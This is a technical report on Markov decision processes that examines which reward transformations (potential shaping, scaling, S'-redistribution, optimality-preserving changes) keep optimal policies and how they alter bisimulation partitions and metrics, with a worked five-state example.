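# Reward changes that preserve optimal policies but alter bisimulation between states

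## Background: rewards, optimal behaviour and bisimulation

A reward function assigns a number to each action an agent can take in each state of a decision problem. The rewards and the probabilities of moving between states together determine which behaviour is best and which states are equivalent. Under the standard definition of equivalence, called bisimulation, two states are equivalent when every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves equivalent. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, use this equivalence to shrink large problems and to transfer what an agent has learned from one problem to another.

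Many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change what an agent should do. But bisimulation compares states using the rewards themselves, so the choice among these functions may affect which states are equivalent.

### Markov decision processes

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent is in a state s and chooses an action a. It then moves to a successor state s' with probability P(s'|s,a) and receives a reward R(s,a,s'). The transition probabilities, which make up the dynamics of the MDP, depend only on the current state and action.

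For planning, the reward matters only through its average over successor states, the expected reward:

r(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) R(s,a,s'), summing over s'.

If an action gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability, its expected reward is 5, and an agent that maximises expected reward is indifferent between it and a certain reward of 5. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, let the reward be random even for a fixed state and action, but their distances between states use only its mean.

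A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value at a state is the expected sum of the rewards that follow, where the reward after one step counts γ times its face value, the reward after two steps γ² times, and so on. An optimal policy has the highest value attainable from every state at once. There may be several such policies, but they all share one optimal value function V*, which satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

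V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V*(s') ].

The bracketed term is the optimal action value Q*(s,a), the expected return if the agent takes action a now and behaves optimally afterwards. To compute V*, one can start from a guess of zero for every state and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the equation. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, restate the standard theorem that these guesses converge to V*.

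The optimal advantage is A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s). It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. Its magnitude is the expected return an agent loses by taking the action once and behaving optimally afterwards. Because the subtraction removes the value of the state itself, a state with high value and a state with low value can have identical advantages.

### Which states are the same

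*Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) illustrates why merging states is useful with a grid that an agent must cross to reach goal cells. If an exact copy of the grid is stacked on top, and each move is equally likely to land the agent in either layer, the number of states doubles but the planning problem stays the same. A good definition of state equivalence should therefore treat each cell and its copy as one state.

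Bisimulation comes from concurrency theory, the part of computer science that deals with interacting processes, where Milner and Park introduced it around 1980. Larsen and Skou extended it to probabilistic systems, and Givan, Dean and Greig brought it to MDPs in 2003. Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues recount this history in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) and call the addition of rewards a minor modification. It adds only one line to the definition, but its consequences are substantial, as discussed below.

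The definition, as Ferns and colleagues state it after Givan, Dean and Greig, runs as follows. An equivalence relation on the states is a bisimulation relation if, whenever s and t are equivalent, two conditions hold for every action a:

- r(s,a) = r(t,a);
- for every equivalence class C, the probability of landing somewhere in C is the same from s under a as from t under a.

The second condition refers to the classes of the relation being defined, so more than one relation can satisfy both conditions. The relation that equates each state only with itself always does. The largest such relation is the useful one because it merges as many states as the conditions permit. Two states are bisimilar if this largest relation links them, and its classes divide the state space into what this report calls the partition. A partition is finer when it makes more distinctions between states and coarser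 when it makes fewer.

Bisimilar states have the same optimal value, which follows by induction on the iterations that compute V*. The initial estimate is zero everywhere, so it is equal on bisimilar states. Suppose the estimate after n iterations is constant on each bisimulation class, and let s and t be bisimilar. Each action gives s and t the same expected reward and the same probability of reaching each class, so the expected continuation value is the same. The best action is therefore worth the same in both states, so the next estimate is also constant on each class. The equality holds in the limit, which is V*.

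Dean and Givan (1997), in the earlier paper *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, find the partition by refining a rough one. They use the reward to form the initial partition, which puts two states together if they have the same immediate reward for every action. They then repeatedly look for a block whose states differ in their probability of moving into some other block under some action, and split it. The procedure stops when no block needs splitting. The result is the unique coarsest partition that respects both the rewards and the dynamics, and solving the smaller MDP whose states are the blocks gives a solution to the original.

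Without rewards, this procedure would start with a single block holding every state. Every action leads from every state into that block with probability 1, so the procedure would stop without splitting it, leaving all states merged. The dynamics only extend distinctions that the rewards create, by separating states that differ in their chances of reaching states with different rewards.

Ferns and colleagues give a four-state example in which changing only the reward changes which states are bisimilar. It has one action, and only the state v can carry a non-zero reward. If v's reward is zero, all four states are bisimilar, whatever the transition probabilities. If v's reward is positive, v forms its own class, and two of the other states are bisimilar only if they have the same probability of moving to v.

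Dean and Givan state explicitly that the starting partition is a choice. In classical planning, it might separate only goal states from all others. Reward is the natural starting point for an MDP because the aim is to preserve the solution, and merging states with different rewards could lose it.

The definition requires an action in s to match the action of the same name in t. Ravindran and Barto, in *SMDP Homomorphisms*, remove this requirement with MDP homomorphisms, which are maps between MDPs that may relabel the actions differently in each state. In a symmetric grid, for example, going east from one cell can match going north from its mirror image. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, prove that some homomorphism merges two states exactly when each action of either state has a counterpart in the other, whatever its name, with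 the same expected reward and the same probability of moving into each equivalence class.

### From equivalence to distance

Exact equivalence is brittle. In the four-state example, let v's reward be barely above zero and let two other states differ by a hair in their probability of reaching it. They are no longer bisimilar, although for any practical purpose they are the same. Since people usually estimate transition probabilities from data, exact agreement will be rare. Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance, the bisimulation metric. In the form that Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, use, it is the function d that satisfies

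d(s,t) = max over a of [ |r(s,a) − r(t,a)| + γ W(d) ],

where W(d) is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions over successor states, the one that follows action a in s and the one that follows a in t.

The Wasserstein distance W(d) measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution over states into another. Moving an amount p of probability from state x to state y adds p·d(x,y) to the total, and W(d) is the smallest total possible. For example, if action a leads from s to x for certain, but from t to x or y with equal chance, then half the probability is already in place and the other half must move from x to y, so W(d) = d(x,y)/2. When every action has a single certain outcome, there is only one way to move the probability, and Castro proves that W(d) is then the distance between the two successor states.

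Because d appears on both sides of its equation, we compute it in rounds, as with V*, starting from zero for every pair of states. The first round picks up differences in immediate reward, the second adds discounted differences one step ahead, and so on. After n rounds the remaining error is at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) times the largest difference in reward, according to Tao and colleagues. The original version by Ferns and colleagues weights the two terms separately, and the natural choice for an MDP is 1 − γ on the reward term and γ on the transition term. These weights multiply every distance by 1 − γ, so the same pairs of states have distance zero.

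The metric is useful because the distance between two states is zero exactly when they are bisimilar, and is never less than the difference between their optimal values, |V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s,t). *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) uses such distances during learning. The agent starts with a coarse version of its task, and a bisimulation metric bounds the error this version introduces. The agent moves to a finer version once its remaining learning error is as small as that error.

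The reverse inequality does not hold. Castro constructs an MDP in which two states have the same optimal value but are arbitrarily far apart. This happens because the distance takes a maximum over all actions, including ones that no sensible agent would take. Castro calls this pessimism and considers it a hindrance when only good behaviour is of interest, but it can be an advantage for someone who needs a guarantee about every possible course of action.

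### Carrying values to another model

A relation between states can also connect two different models of the world. When an agent replaces its model with a better one, anything it had attached to the old states, such as their values or a policy, may refer to states that the new model doesn't contain. A state correspondence, a rule for which states count as the same, lets each new state take over what was attached to its partner. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed transferring a utility function this way, through a map from new states to old ones, but used a form of bisimulation that matches transitions and observations and leaves rewards out. For two MDPs with rewards, one can combine them into a single large MDP with no transitions between the halves and check which states of one half are bisimilar to which states of the other. Tao and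 colleagues credit that construction to Phillips and replace it with a distance defined directly between states of different MDPs. In their analysis, the agent in a new state does what its old policy prescribed in the matching old state, and they bound the resulting loss by a weighted sum of the distance between the two models and the loss the policy already had in the old one. In all the versions that include reward, which states match depends partly on the reward, so two people who agree on everything an agent should do in the old model could write down different rewards to express it and get different correspondences for the new one.

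### A five-state example

A small example MDP has five states (p, q, h, k and g), two actions (go and stay) and discount factor γ = 1/2. From every state, go leads to g and stay leaves the agent where it is. Nothing is random, so the expected reward is the reward itself. Each pair in the table gives the figure for go first and for stay second.

| State | Reward r | Q* | V* | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
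| p | 1, 0 | 1, 1/2 | 1 | 0, −1/2 |
| q | 1, 0 | 1, 1/2 | 1 | 0, −1/2 |
| h | 3, 1 | 3, 5/2 | 3 | 0, −1/2 |
| k | 1, −1 | 1, −1/2 | 1 | 0, −3/2 |
| g | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |

The agent can never leave state g and receives no reward there, so V*(g) = 0 and both actions are equally good. In p, going gives a reward of 1 and nothing afterwards, for a total of 1. Staying for one step and then going gives 0 now and 1 a step later, discounted by half, for a total of 1/2. Going is therefore optimal in p, and staying is worse by 1/2. In h, going gives 3, while staying for one step first gives 1 + ½·3 = 5/2, so staying is again worse by 1/2. In k, going gives 1, while staying for one step first gives −1 + ½·1 = −1/2, so staying is worse by 3/2.

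To find the partition, we first group the states by immediate reward. Only p and q have the same rewards for both actions, so the initial blocks are {p,q}, {h}, {k} and {g}. Only {p,q} could split further. From either state, go leads to g and stay leads back into {p,q}, so the block does not split and the partition is final. If every reward in the table were zero, all five states would be in one class.

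Going earns 1 in both p and k and leads to the same place, so it adds nothing to the distance between them. Staying earns 0 in p and −1 in k, a gap of 1, and leaves the agent facing the same pair of states, now at half weight. The distance therefore satisfies d(p,k) = 1 + d(p,k)/2, so d(p,k) = 2, which is the sum of the gaps over time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ⋯. Yet p and k have the same optimal value and the same optimal action. The distance comes entirely from the penalty for staying in k, which an optimal agent never incurs, so this is a small example of the pessimism Castro describes.

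States h and p are separated for a different reason. In both, going is best and delaying by one step lowers the return by exactly 1/2. But the reward is higher in h than in p for either action, by 2 for going and by 1 for staying, and the distance between the two states is 2, equal to the difference in their optimal values. If a more detailed model replaced this one, a correspondence built on the partition could match a new state to p or q interchangeably, but it would have to keep h and k distinct from them and from each other.

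These results are for one particular column of rewards. With other columns, go is still the only optimal action in p, q, h and k, and both actions are still optimal in g. Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of states, produces infinitely many such columns. This raises the question of whether another reward that makes the same actions optimal must also give the same partition.

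## Which reward changes leave optimal behaviour alone

Some of the reward columns that keep the same actions optimal in the five-state example do so only because of that example's dynamics, while others would do so under any dynamics. This difference matters for a correspondence between two world models because a new model usually has different dynamics.

### Potential shaping

Designers often change a reward to speed up learning. If the only reward is at a distant goal, an agent that learns by trial and error may take very long to reach it by chance, so the designer adds smaller rewards along the way. These can make it optimal never to reach the goal. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 with every move and earns 100 at the goal, with no discounting. With a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, the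 bicycle gains 2 by moving forward and loses 1 by moving back. It therefore gains 1 from every round trip, and going back and forth for ever earns more than arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 with an agent learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that such rewards are safe if they take the form of potential shaping:

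F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Here Φ(s) is the potential of state s. If the potentials along the road are 0, 3, 6 and 9, the bicycle still gains 3 for each step forward but loses 3 for each step back, so a round trip earns no net bonus.

The proof that shaping is safe takes one line of algebra. Follow any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the discounted shaping terms over the first T steps:

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), summing over t from 0 to T − 1.

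Every potential between the two ends is added when the path enters the state and subtracted when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. With finitely many states the potentials are bounded, so γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as the path gets longer. The discounted shaping rewards along an infinite path therefore sum to −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state but not on the agent's actions.

It follows that shaping lowers the value of every policy at s by the same amount, Φ(s). Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state the shifts for an arbitrary policy. For optimal policies they are:

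- Q*(s,a) becomes Q*(s,a) − Φ(s);
- V*(s) becomes V*(s) − Φ(s);
- A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) does not change, because the two shifts cancel.

The optimal actions are those with A* = 0, so they stay the same. Klassen derives these equations differently, by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for Q* and observing that the result is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. Klassen also points out that near-optimal policies remain near-optimal, since shaping does not change how far each policy falls short of the optimum. The argument does not depend on the transition probabilities, so shaping preserves optimal policies under all dynamics.

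For example, let Φ(h) = 2 in the five-state MDP and let Φ be zero elsewhere. The reward for going from h to g changes from 3 to 3 + 0 − 2 = 1, and the reward for staying in h changes from 1 to 1 + ½·2 − 2 = 0. The optimal value of h drops from 3 to 1, but staying for one step and then going is still worth 1/2 less than going immediately.

If the potential Φ is the optimal value function V*, then the shaped problem has an optimal value of zero everywhere, which Klassen remarks would make learning easy. The expected reward becomes r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a)V*(s') − V*(s), which equals Q*(s,a) − V*(s), so shaping can produce the optimal advantage A* as a reward.

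V* is unknown until the problem is solved, but a rough estimate of it can serve as the potential. In one of the experiments that Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid and receives a reward of −1 per step. Each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. The potential is minus the estimated number of remaining steps, which is the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Ng and colleagues found that such potentials could cut learning time substantially. An engineer's training reward may therefore include a term that was meant only to speed up learning and doesn't affect which behaviour is optimal.

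### Why no other added term is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* states in its abstract that any other transformation may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". For any added term F that is not a shaping term, there are some dynamics and an original reward R for which R + F and R have different optimal policies. Because the dynamics and R are chosen to suit F, this still leaves room for plenty of harmless changes in any particular MDP.

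In state p of the example, lowering the reward for staying from 0 to −1 leaves the optimal action unchanged but is not shaping. Going is still optimal, but staying is now worse than going by 3/2 instead of 1/2, and shaping cannot alter an advantage. The same reward change does alter the optimal action if the dynamics change so that the action named stay carries the agent from p to h, whose value is 3. Under the original reward, that action is then worth 0 + ½·3 = 3/2, which is more than the 1 for going. Under the altered reward it is worth only 1/2, so going is better.

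Doubling every reward preserves optimal behaviour, and this is consistent with the converse. Doubling R amounts to adding F = R, which is usually not a shaping term. This F is safe when the original reward is R, but adding the same F to −R/2 gives R/2, which reverses the preferences. The theorem concerns a fixed term chosen without knowing the reward it will be added to, whereas the term added by scaling depends on the original reward.

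An adversary who can choose any dynamics can send the agent from any state to any other in a single step, even across a grid. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that potential shaping can still be the only safe added term when the adversary is restricted to a list of allowed transitions (s,a,s') and must give every other transition probability zero. For example, we might know that the world is a grid and that agents move between neighbouring cells, but not where the walls are or how often a move fails. The result covers every original reward and all dynamics that fit the list, provided the list has "distinguishing actions". This means that whenever the agent could move from s to either of two different states, there are two different actions, one of which can lead to the first state and the other to the second.

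Their proof runs in four steps.

1. Take R = 0 as the original reward. Every policy is optimal under it, so every policy must also be optimal under F alone, whatever the allowed dynamics.
2. F cannot depend on the action. If a earned more than a' on the way from s to s', one could choose dynamics in which both actions lead from s to s' for certain, and a' would then be suboptimal.
3. Any two infinite paths from the same state earn the same total under F. To see this, choose dynamics in which the agent can follow either path with certainty. If the paths would need one action to lead to two places, use a distinguishing action for one of them, which by step 2 leaves its rewards alone. Since every policy is optimal, following either path earns the optimal value.
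4. Define Φ(s) as minus the total that every path from s earns. A path that starts with a step to s' earns F(s,s') plus γ times the total from s', so −Φ(s) = F(s,s') − γΦ(s'). Rearranged, this is F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The result fails without this condition. If each state has only one action, which leads to one of several successors at random, there is only one policy. That policy is optimal under every reward, so any F leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, whether or not it has the shaping form.

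Jenner and colleagues also give a test for a given F that doesn't require searching for a potential. It applies when, after any two steps out of the same state, one more step from each can reach a common state. F is then a shaping term exactly when any two two-step paths with the same start and the same end have the same discounted total under F. In the example, an agent in p can go to g and remain there, or stay once and then go. Lowering the reward for staying in p by 1 adds 0 along the first path and −1 along the second, so it fails. The shaping of h passes because going and then remaining in g adds −2 + 0, and staying and then going adds −1 + ½·(−2), which is also −2.

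Some extensions let the potential depend on the time step or on the action as well as the state. Jenner and colleagues recover both kinds from an analogy with physics, where certain changes to a system's equations leave its motion unchanged. The resulting rewards generally depend on the time or on the agent's next action, so they are no longer functions R(s,a,s'), and bisimulation as defined above does not apply to them.

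### Scaling, constants and terminal states

In utility theory, the study of preferences over uncertain outcomes, multiplying a utility function by a positive constant and adding another constant doesn't change the preferences it represents. Multiplying every reward by a constant c > 0 likewise always preserves optimal behaviour, because it multiplies V*, Q* and A* by c, and an advantage of zero stays zero under any dynamics.

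Multiplying every reward by a positive constant preserves optimal policies, but other increasing functions that keep zero at zero can change them, because rewards add up over time and these functions do not preserve sums. Suppose one action earns 1 now and 1 a step later, and another earns 1.2 now and nothing more. With γ = 1/2, the totals are 1.5 and 1.2, so the first action is optimal. Cubing every reward changes the totals to 1.5 and about 1.73, which makes the second action optimal. Skalse and colleagues confirm that transformations of this kind do not preserve optimal policies in general.

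Adding a constant k to every reward leaves optimal behaviour unchanged if the problem never ends, because it is a special case of shaping. With the constant potential Φ = −k/(1 − γ), the shaping term is (γ − 1)Φ = k at every step. The value of every state rises by k/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of k per step forever. A learner whose estimates all start at zero may explore differently after the shift, but the policy it should learn is the same.

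Many problems do end, however. Skalse and colleagues define a terminal state as one that the agent can never leave and where every reward is zero, and they require Φ to be zero there. The constant potential breaks this requirement unless k = 0. The example shows what can happen if g is terminal and somebody adds 2 to every reward outside it. From p:

- going earns 1 + 2 = 3, and then nothing;
- staying for ever earns 2 + 1 + ½ + ⋯ = 4.

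Originally the totals were 1 and 0, so the constant has changed the optimal policy. Any k above 1 changes it here, since going earns 1 + k and staying for ever earns 2k. If g were an ordinary state that also paid 2 per step, its value would be 4 and going from p would earn 3 + ½·4 = 5. Staying once and then going would earn 2 + ½·5 = 4.5, which is worse by 1/2, as in the original problem.

The telescoping sum explains why. When an episode ends after T steps, the shaping terms add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term no longer has to vanish, and it depends on when and where the episode ends, which the agent can influence. Setting Φ to zero in terminal states removes it. A constant reward per step can therefore change which policy is optimal in a task that ends. In the grid experiment above, without the penalty of 1 per step, an agent that never reached the goal would do as well as any other.

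Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define potentials without a condition on terminal states. This is fine as long as the final state is treated as an ordinary state, where the agent keeps collecting the transformed reward.

### Spreading reward over successor states

Skalse and colleagues call a change from R₁ to R₂ an S'-redistribution if it leaves the expected reward r(s,a) the same for every state and action. For example, if an action gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability, depending on the next state, replacing both rewards with 5 leaves the expected reward the same. An S'-redistribution can also change the rewards of impossible transitions arbitrarily, since these have no weight in the average. If every action has a single certain outcome, it can change only the rewards of impossible transitions.

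S'-redistribution leaves Q*, V* and A* unchanged, because the Bellman equation depends on the reward only through the expected reward r(s,a). Conversely, two rewards with the same Q* under the same dynamics must have the same expected reward, because Q* and the dynamics determine it: r(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a)V*(s').

But the change is safe only under the dynamics used to compute the averages. Suppose the agent can choose a certain reward of 4 instead of the action above, and expects the same future rewards after either choice. At even odds, it should take the action under both versions. If the chance of the 10 drops to one in ten, the action's expected reward in the original version is 1, so the agent should decline it, but the redistributed version still gives 5, so the agent would still take it.

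A shaped reward should be written as a function of the successor state, because the shaping term contains Φ(s'). Suppose Φ(h) = 6 in the example and someone records the shaped rewards of h as fixed numbers for its two actions, 3 − 6 = −3 for going and 1 + ½·6 − 6 = −2 for staying. Going is still optimal, because staying first would give −2 + ½·(−3) = −3.5. If the dynamics then change so that both actions lead from h to g, going is better under the original rewards of 3 and 1, but staying is better under the recorded ones. Recomputing the shaping term for the new successor would give −5 for staying, and going would still be better by 2. The guarantee that shaping is safe under all dynamics holds for rewards of the form R(s,a,s'), but is lost when they are averaged over successors.

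Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping and S'-redistribution together can turn any reward into any other with the same optimal advantage A*. Suppose R₁ and R₂ have the same A*. Shaping R₁ with the potential Φ = V₁* − V₂* changes its optimal value to V₂* and leaves its advantage unchanged, so the shaped reward has the same Q* as R₂. It can therefore differ from R₂ only by S'-redistribution.

If the dynamics are known but the original reward is not, the added terms F guaranteed to preserve optimal policies are still those built from potential shaping and S'-redistribution. This case lies between the converse of Ng and colleagues and the case of a single MDP. Step 1 of the proof by Jenner and colleagues still applies, so every action must be optimal under F alone. If V_F is the optimal value function under F, the expected value of F for s and a is then V_F(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a)V_F(s') for every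 action. The shaping term with potential −V_F has the same expected value, so F equals that term up to S'-redistribution.

### Every reward with the same optimal actions

If both the dynamics and the original reward are fixed, far more changes are safe. Skalse and colleagues describe all of them at once. R₂ comes from R₁ by an optimality-preserving transformation if there is some function Ψ of states such that, for every state s and action a,

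r₂(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a)Ψ(s') ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under R₁.

The function Ψ must be the optimal value function of R₂. Every state has at least one optimal action under R₁, so equality holds for at least one action, and Ψ(s) is the maximum of the left-hand side over all actions. That is the Bellman optimality equation for R₂, which has only one solution, so Ψ = V₂*. The left-hand side is then Q₂*(s,a), and equality holds exactly for the actions that are optimal under R₂. By the definition of the transformation, these are also the actions optimal under R₁. Conversely, if two rewards have the same optimal actions in every state, Ψ = V₂* satisfies the definition. Hence two rewards have the same set of optimal policies under given dynamics exactly when an optimality-preserving transformation connects them.

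Read as a recipe, the definition allows someone to choose any new value for each state, and any positive loss for each suboptimal action. The required expected reward is then

r₂(s,a) = Ψ(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a)Ψ(s') − loss(s,a),

where the loss is zero for optimal actions. To give state p a value of 10 and make staying cost 4, with g still worth 0, set the reward for going to 10 and the reward for staying to 10 − 5 − 4 = 1. Staying once and then going is worth 1 + ½·10 = 6, which is 4 less than going at once. The new numbers have almost nothing in common with the old ones, but an optimal agent behaves as before.

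The transformation has to preserve the whole set of optimal actions, and keeping one previously optimal policy optimal is not enough. Replacing the reward with zero keeps every previously optimal policy optimal, because all policies are then optimal. In the example, however, it also makes staying in p as good as going, so it does not preserve the set of optimal actions. Skalse and colleagues therefore state their theorem for the set of all optimal policies, or equivalently for a single optimal policy that takes every optimal action with positive probability.

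### Rewards that rank all policies alike

In practice, an agent may not find an optimal policy, and then it matters how the reward ranks the policies the agent does find. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies by expected return from a given distribution over starting states.

Optimality-preserving transformations can change the ranking of policies. Suppose the agent starts in each of the five states with equal probability. One policy stays in p forever and acts optimally elsewhere, and another stays in q forever and acts optimally elsewhere. Under the original reward, they tie because each earns 0 from the state where it stays, when it could have earned 1. If the reward for staying in p is lowered to −1, as before, staying there forever is worth −2. The first policy then ranks below the second, although the optimal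 policies are unchanged.

Skalse and Abate show that two rewards order all policies alike under given dynamics if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) use the same result in *STARC* and explicitly assume that the agent can reach every state. Without this assumption, one could also change the rewards of unreachable states, which never affect any policy's return.

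Positive scaling, shaping and S'-redistribution all preserve the ranking of policies. Scaling by c multiplies every policy's expected return by c, shaping subtracts the average potential of the starting states from it, and S'-redistribution leaves it unchanged. To show that only combinations of these changes preserve the ranking, we can describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its expected return is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the expected rewards. Mixing the frequencies of two policies gives the frequencies of a third, so the possible frequencies form a convex set. If two weighted sums rank all points in such a set the same way, they differ on it only by a positive factor and an added constant. Once the factor is removed, the difference between the two rewards gives every policy the same expected return. As shown above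 for known dynamics, such a difference consists of shaping and S'-redistribution.

### How the classes fit together

Rearranging the definition of A* gives an identity that puts all of these changes side by side:

r(s,a) = V*(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a)V*(s') + A*(s,a).

Under fixed dynamics, the expected reward contains the same information as V* and A* together, so each class of reward changes can be described by its effect on these two functions.

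| Change to the reward | New V* | New A* | Keeps optimal actions under |
|---|---|---|---|
| S'-redistribution | V* | A* | the given dynamics |
| Adding a constant k, no terminal states | V* + k/(1 − γ) | A* | all dynamics |
| Potential shaping | V* − Φ | A* | all dynamics |
| Positive scaling by c | cV* | cA* | all dynamics |
| Shaping, scaling and S'-redistribution combined | any function of states | cA* for some c > 0 | the given dynamics |
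| Optimality-preserving transformation | any function of states | zero where A* is zero, any negative number elsewhere | the given dynamics |

Where there are terminal states, every new V* must be zero in them.

Adding a constant is a case of shaping. Shaping, scaling and S'-redistribution all belong to the combined class, which lies inside the class of optimality-preserving transformations. These classes can differ a lot in size. The five-state example has ten expected rewards, two for each state. If g counts as an ordinary state, shaping can vary them in five independent directions, one for each state's potential, and scaling adds a sixth. Optimality-preserving transformations can vary them in nine, because they can set the five states' values and the four losses from staying in p, q, h and k. The tenth direction would break the tie between the two actions in g.

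## What each reward change does to the partition and to distances

Which actions are optimal depends on how much each action gains or loses in the long run, whereas the partition, for fixed dynamics, depends only on which states have equal expected rewards for each action. Reversing the sign of every reward leaves the partition and all distances unchanged, even though the best policy may become the worst. Adding a bonus for one action in every state also preserves the partition but may well change which policy is optimal.

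Conversely, some reward changes rearrange the partition without changing behaviour. We derive the partition results here from the definitions above, because the published results cited below are closely related but not identical.

### Scaling, constants and S'-redistribution

Multiplying every reward by c > 0 keeps the partition. The products c·r(s,a) and c·r(t,a) are equal exactly when r(s,a) and r(t,a) are, and the condition on transitions doesn't involve rewards. Distances grow by the factor c. To see this, take the distance d for the original reward and multiply it by c. Moving probability between states then costs c times as much, so W(cd) = c·W(d), and

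max over a of [ |c·r(s,a) − c·r(t,a)| + γ W(cd) ] = c·d(s,t).

So cd satisfies the equation that defines the metric for the scaled reward, and that equation has only one solution.

The scale of the rewards matters when somebody merges states that are close but not bisimilar. Ferns and colleagues choose some seed states and merge each with the states within a threshold ε of it. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving ε. In the five-state example, g is at distance 1 from p, so with p as a seed and a threshold of 1, g is merged with p. After doubling, the distance is 2 and g is not merged. Ferns and colleagues fix the scale by assuming that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, which one can arrange by subtracting the smallest reward and dividing by the range. They call this assumption harmless. It doesn't affect the partition, but it makes ε a fraction of the reward range, which shaping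 can change.

Scale also matters when a neural network learns the distances. The network represents each state as a vector and is trained to make distances between vectors match bisimulation distances. Some vector distances, such as cosine distance, have an upper limit, and large rewards can push bisimulation distances above it. *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises most earlier work for overlooking this. It proposes rescaling the rewards to a fixed range and multiplying the reward term of the metric by at most 1 − γ. Within that limit it recommends the largest weight, because a larger weight gives more accurate value estimates. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) gives a formula for the average distance when the agent follows a fixed policy and transitions are deterministic. It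 equals the average reward gap times c_R/(1 − c_T), where c_R and c_T are the weights on the reward and transition terms. With weights 1 and γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 100, and with weights 1 − γ and γ it is 1.

Adding a constant k to every reward changes neither the partition nor any distance, since k cancels in r(s,a) − r(t,a). Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026), in *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, subtract the largest reward from every reward so that their algorithm can start from rewards that are never positive. If terminal states are exempt from the constant, k no longer cancels. For example, adding 2 to every reward outside g raises the distance between p and g from 1 to 4, but, as shown above, it also changes the optimal policy.

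S'-redistribution leaves r(s,a) unchanged, so it changes nothing under the definition used here either. Other definitions are stricter. Joosten and Küfer (2022), in *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes*, require equivalent states to have the same probability of every combination of reward and successor class. Suppose an action leads to u or v with equal chance from both x and y. From x it earns 10 on the way to u and 0 on the way to v, while from y it always earns 5. If u and v are equivalent, then x and y are bisimilar by expected reward, but not by Joosten and Küfer's definition, because only x has a chance of earning 10. Replacing both of x's rewards with 5 is an S'-redistribution, and it merges the two states under their definition. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly criticises metrics that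 compare the average rewards of a fixed policy, because they can assign distance 0 to two states whose reward distributions have different shapes. But comparing distributions separates states by differences that don't affect what an agent maximising expected return should do, which using r(s,a) avoids.

### Shaping can separate almost any two states

After shaping with a potential Φ, the expected reward is

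r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a)Φ(s') − Φ(s).

Suppose we raise Φ by δ at one non-terminal state s and leave it alone elsewhere. For each action a, the expected reward in s falls by δ(1 − γP(s|s,a)), and the expected reward in any other state t rises by γδP(s|t,a), because t may lead to s. Mustafin, Olshevsky and colleagues (2024), in *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers*, use this adjustment with the opposite sign as the basic step of an algorithm for solving MDPs. The gap r'(s,a) − r'(t,a) changes by

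−δ [1 − γP(s|s,a) + γP(s|t,a)].

The bracket is at least 1 − γ, which is positive, so the gap is zero for exactly one value of δ. For every other value, s and t are not bisimilar, no matter how similar they were before.

Almost every potential puts each non-terminal state in a class of its own. For a fixed action and a pair of states s and t, with s non-terminal, the shaped rewards are equal only if the potentials satisfy a linear equation in which Φ(s) has a nonzero coefficient. The solutions form a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space of all potentials. There are finitely many pairs, so a potential drawn from, say, a normal distribution misses all of these surfaces with probability 1. Terminal states always share a class because their rewards and potentials are all zero.

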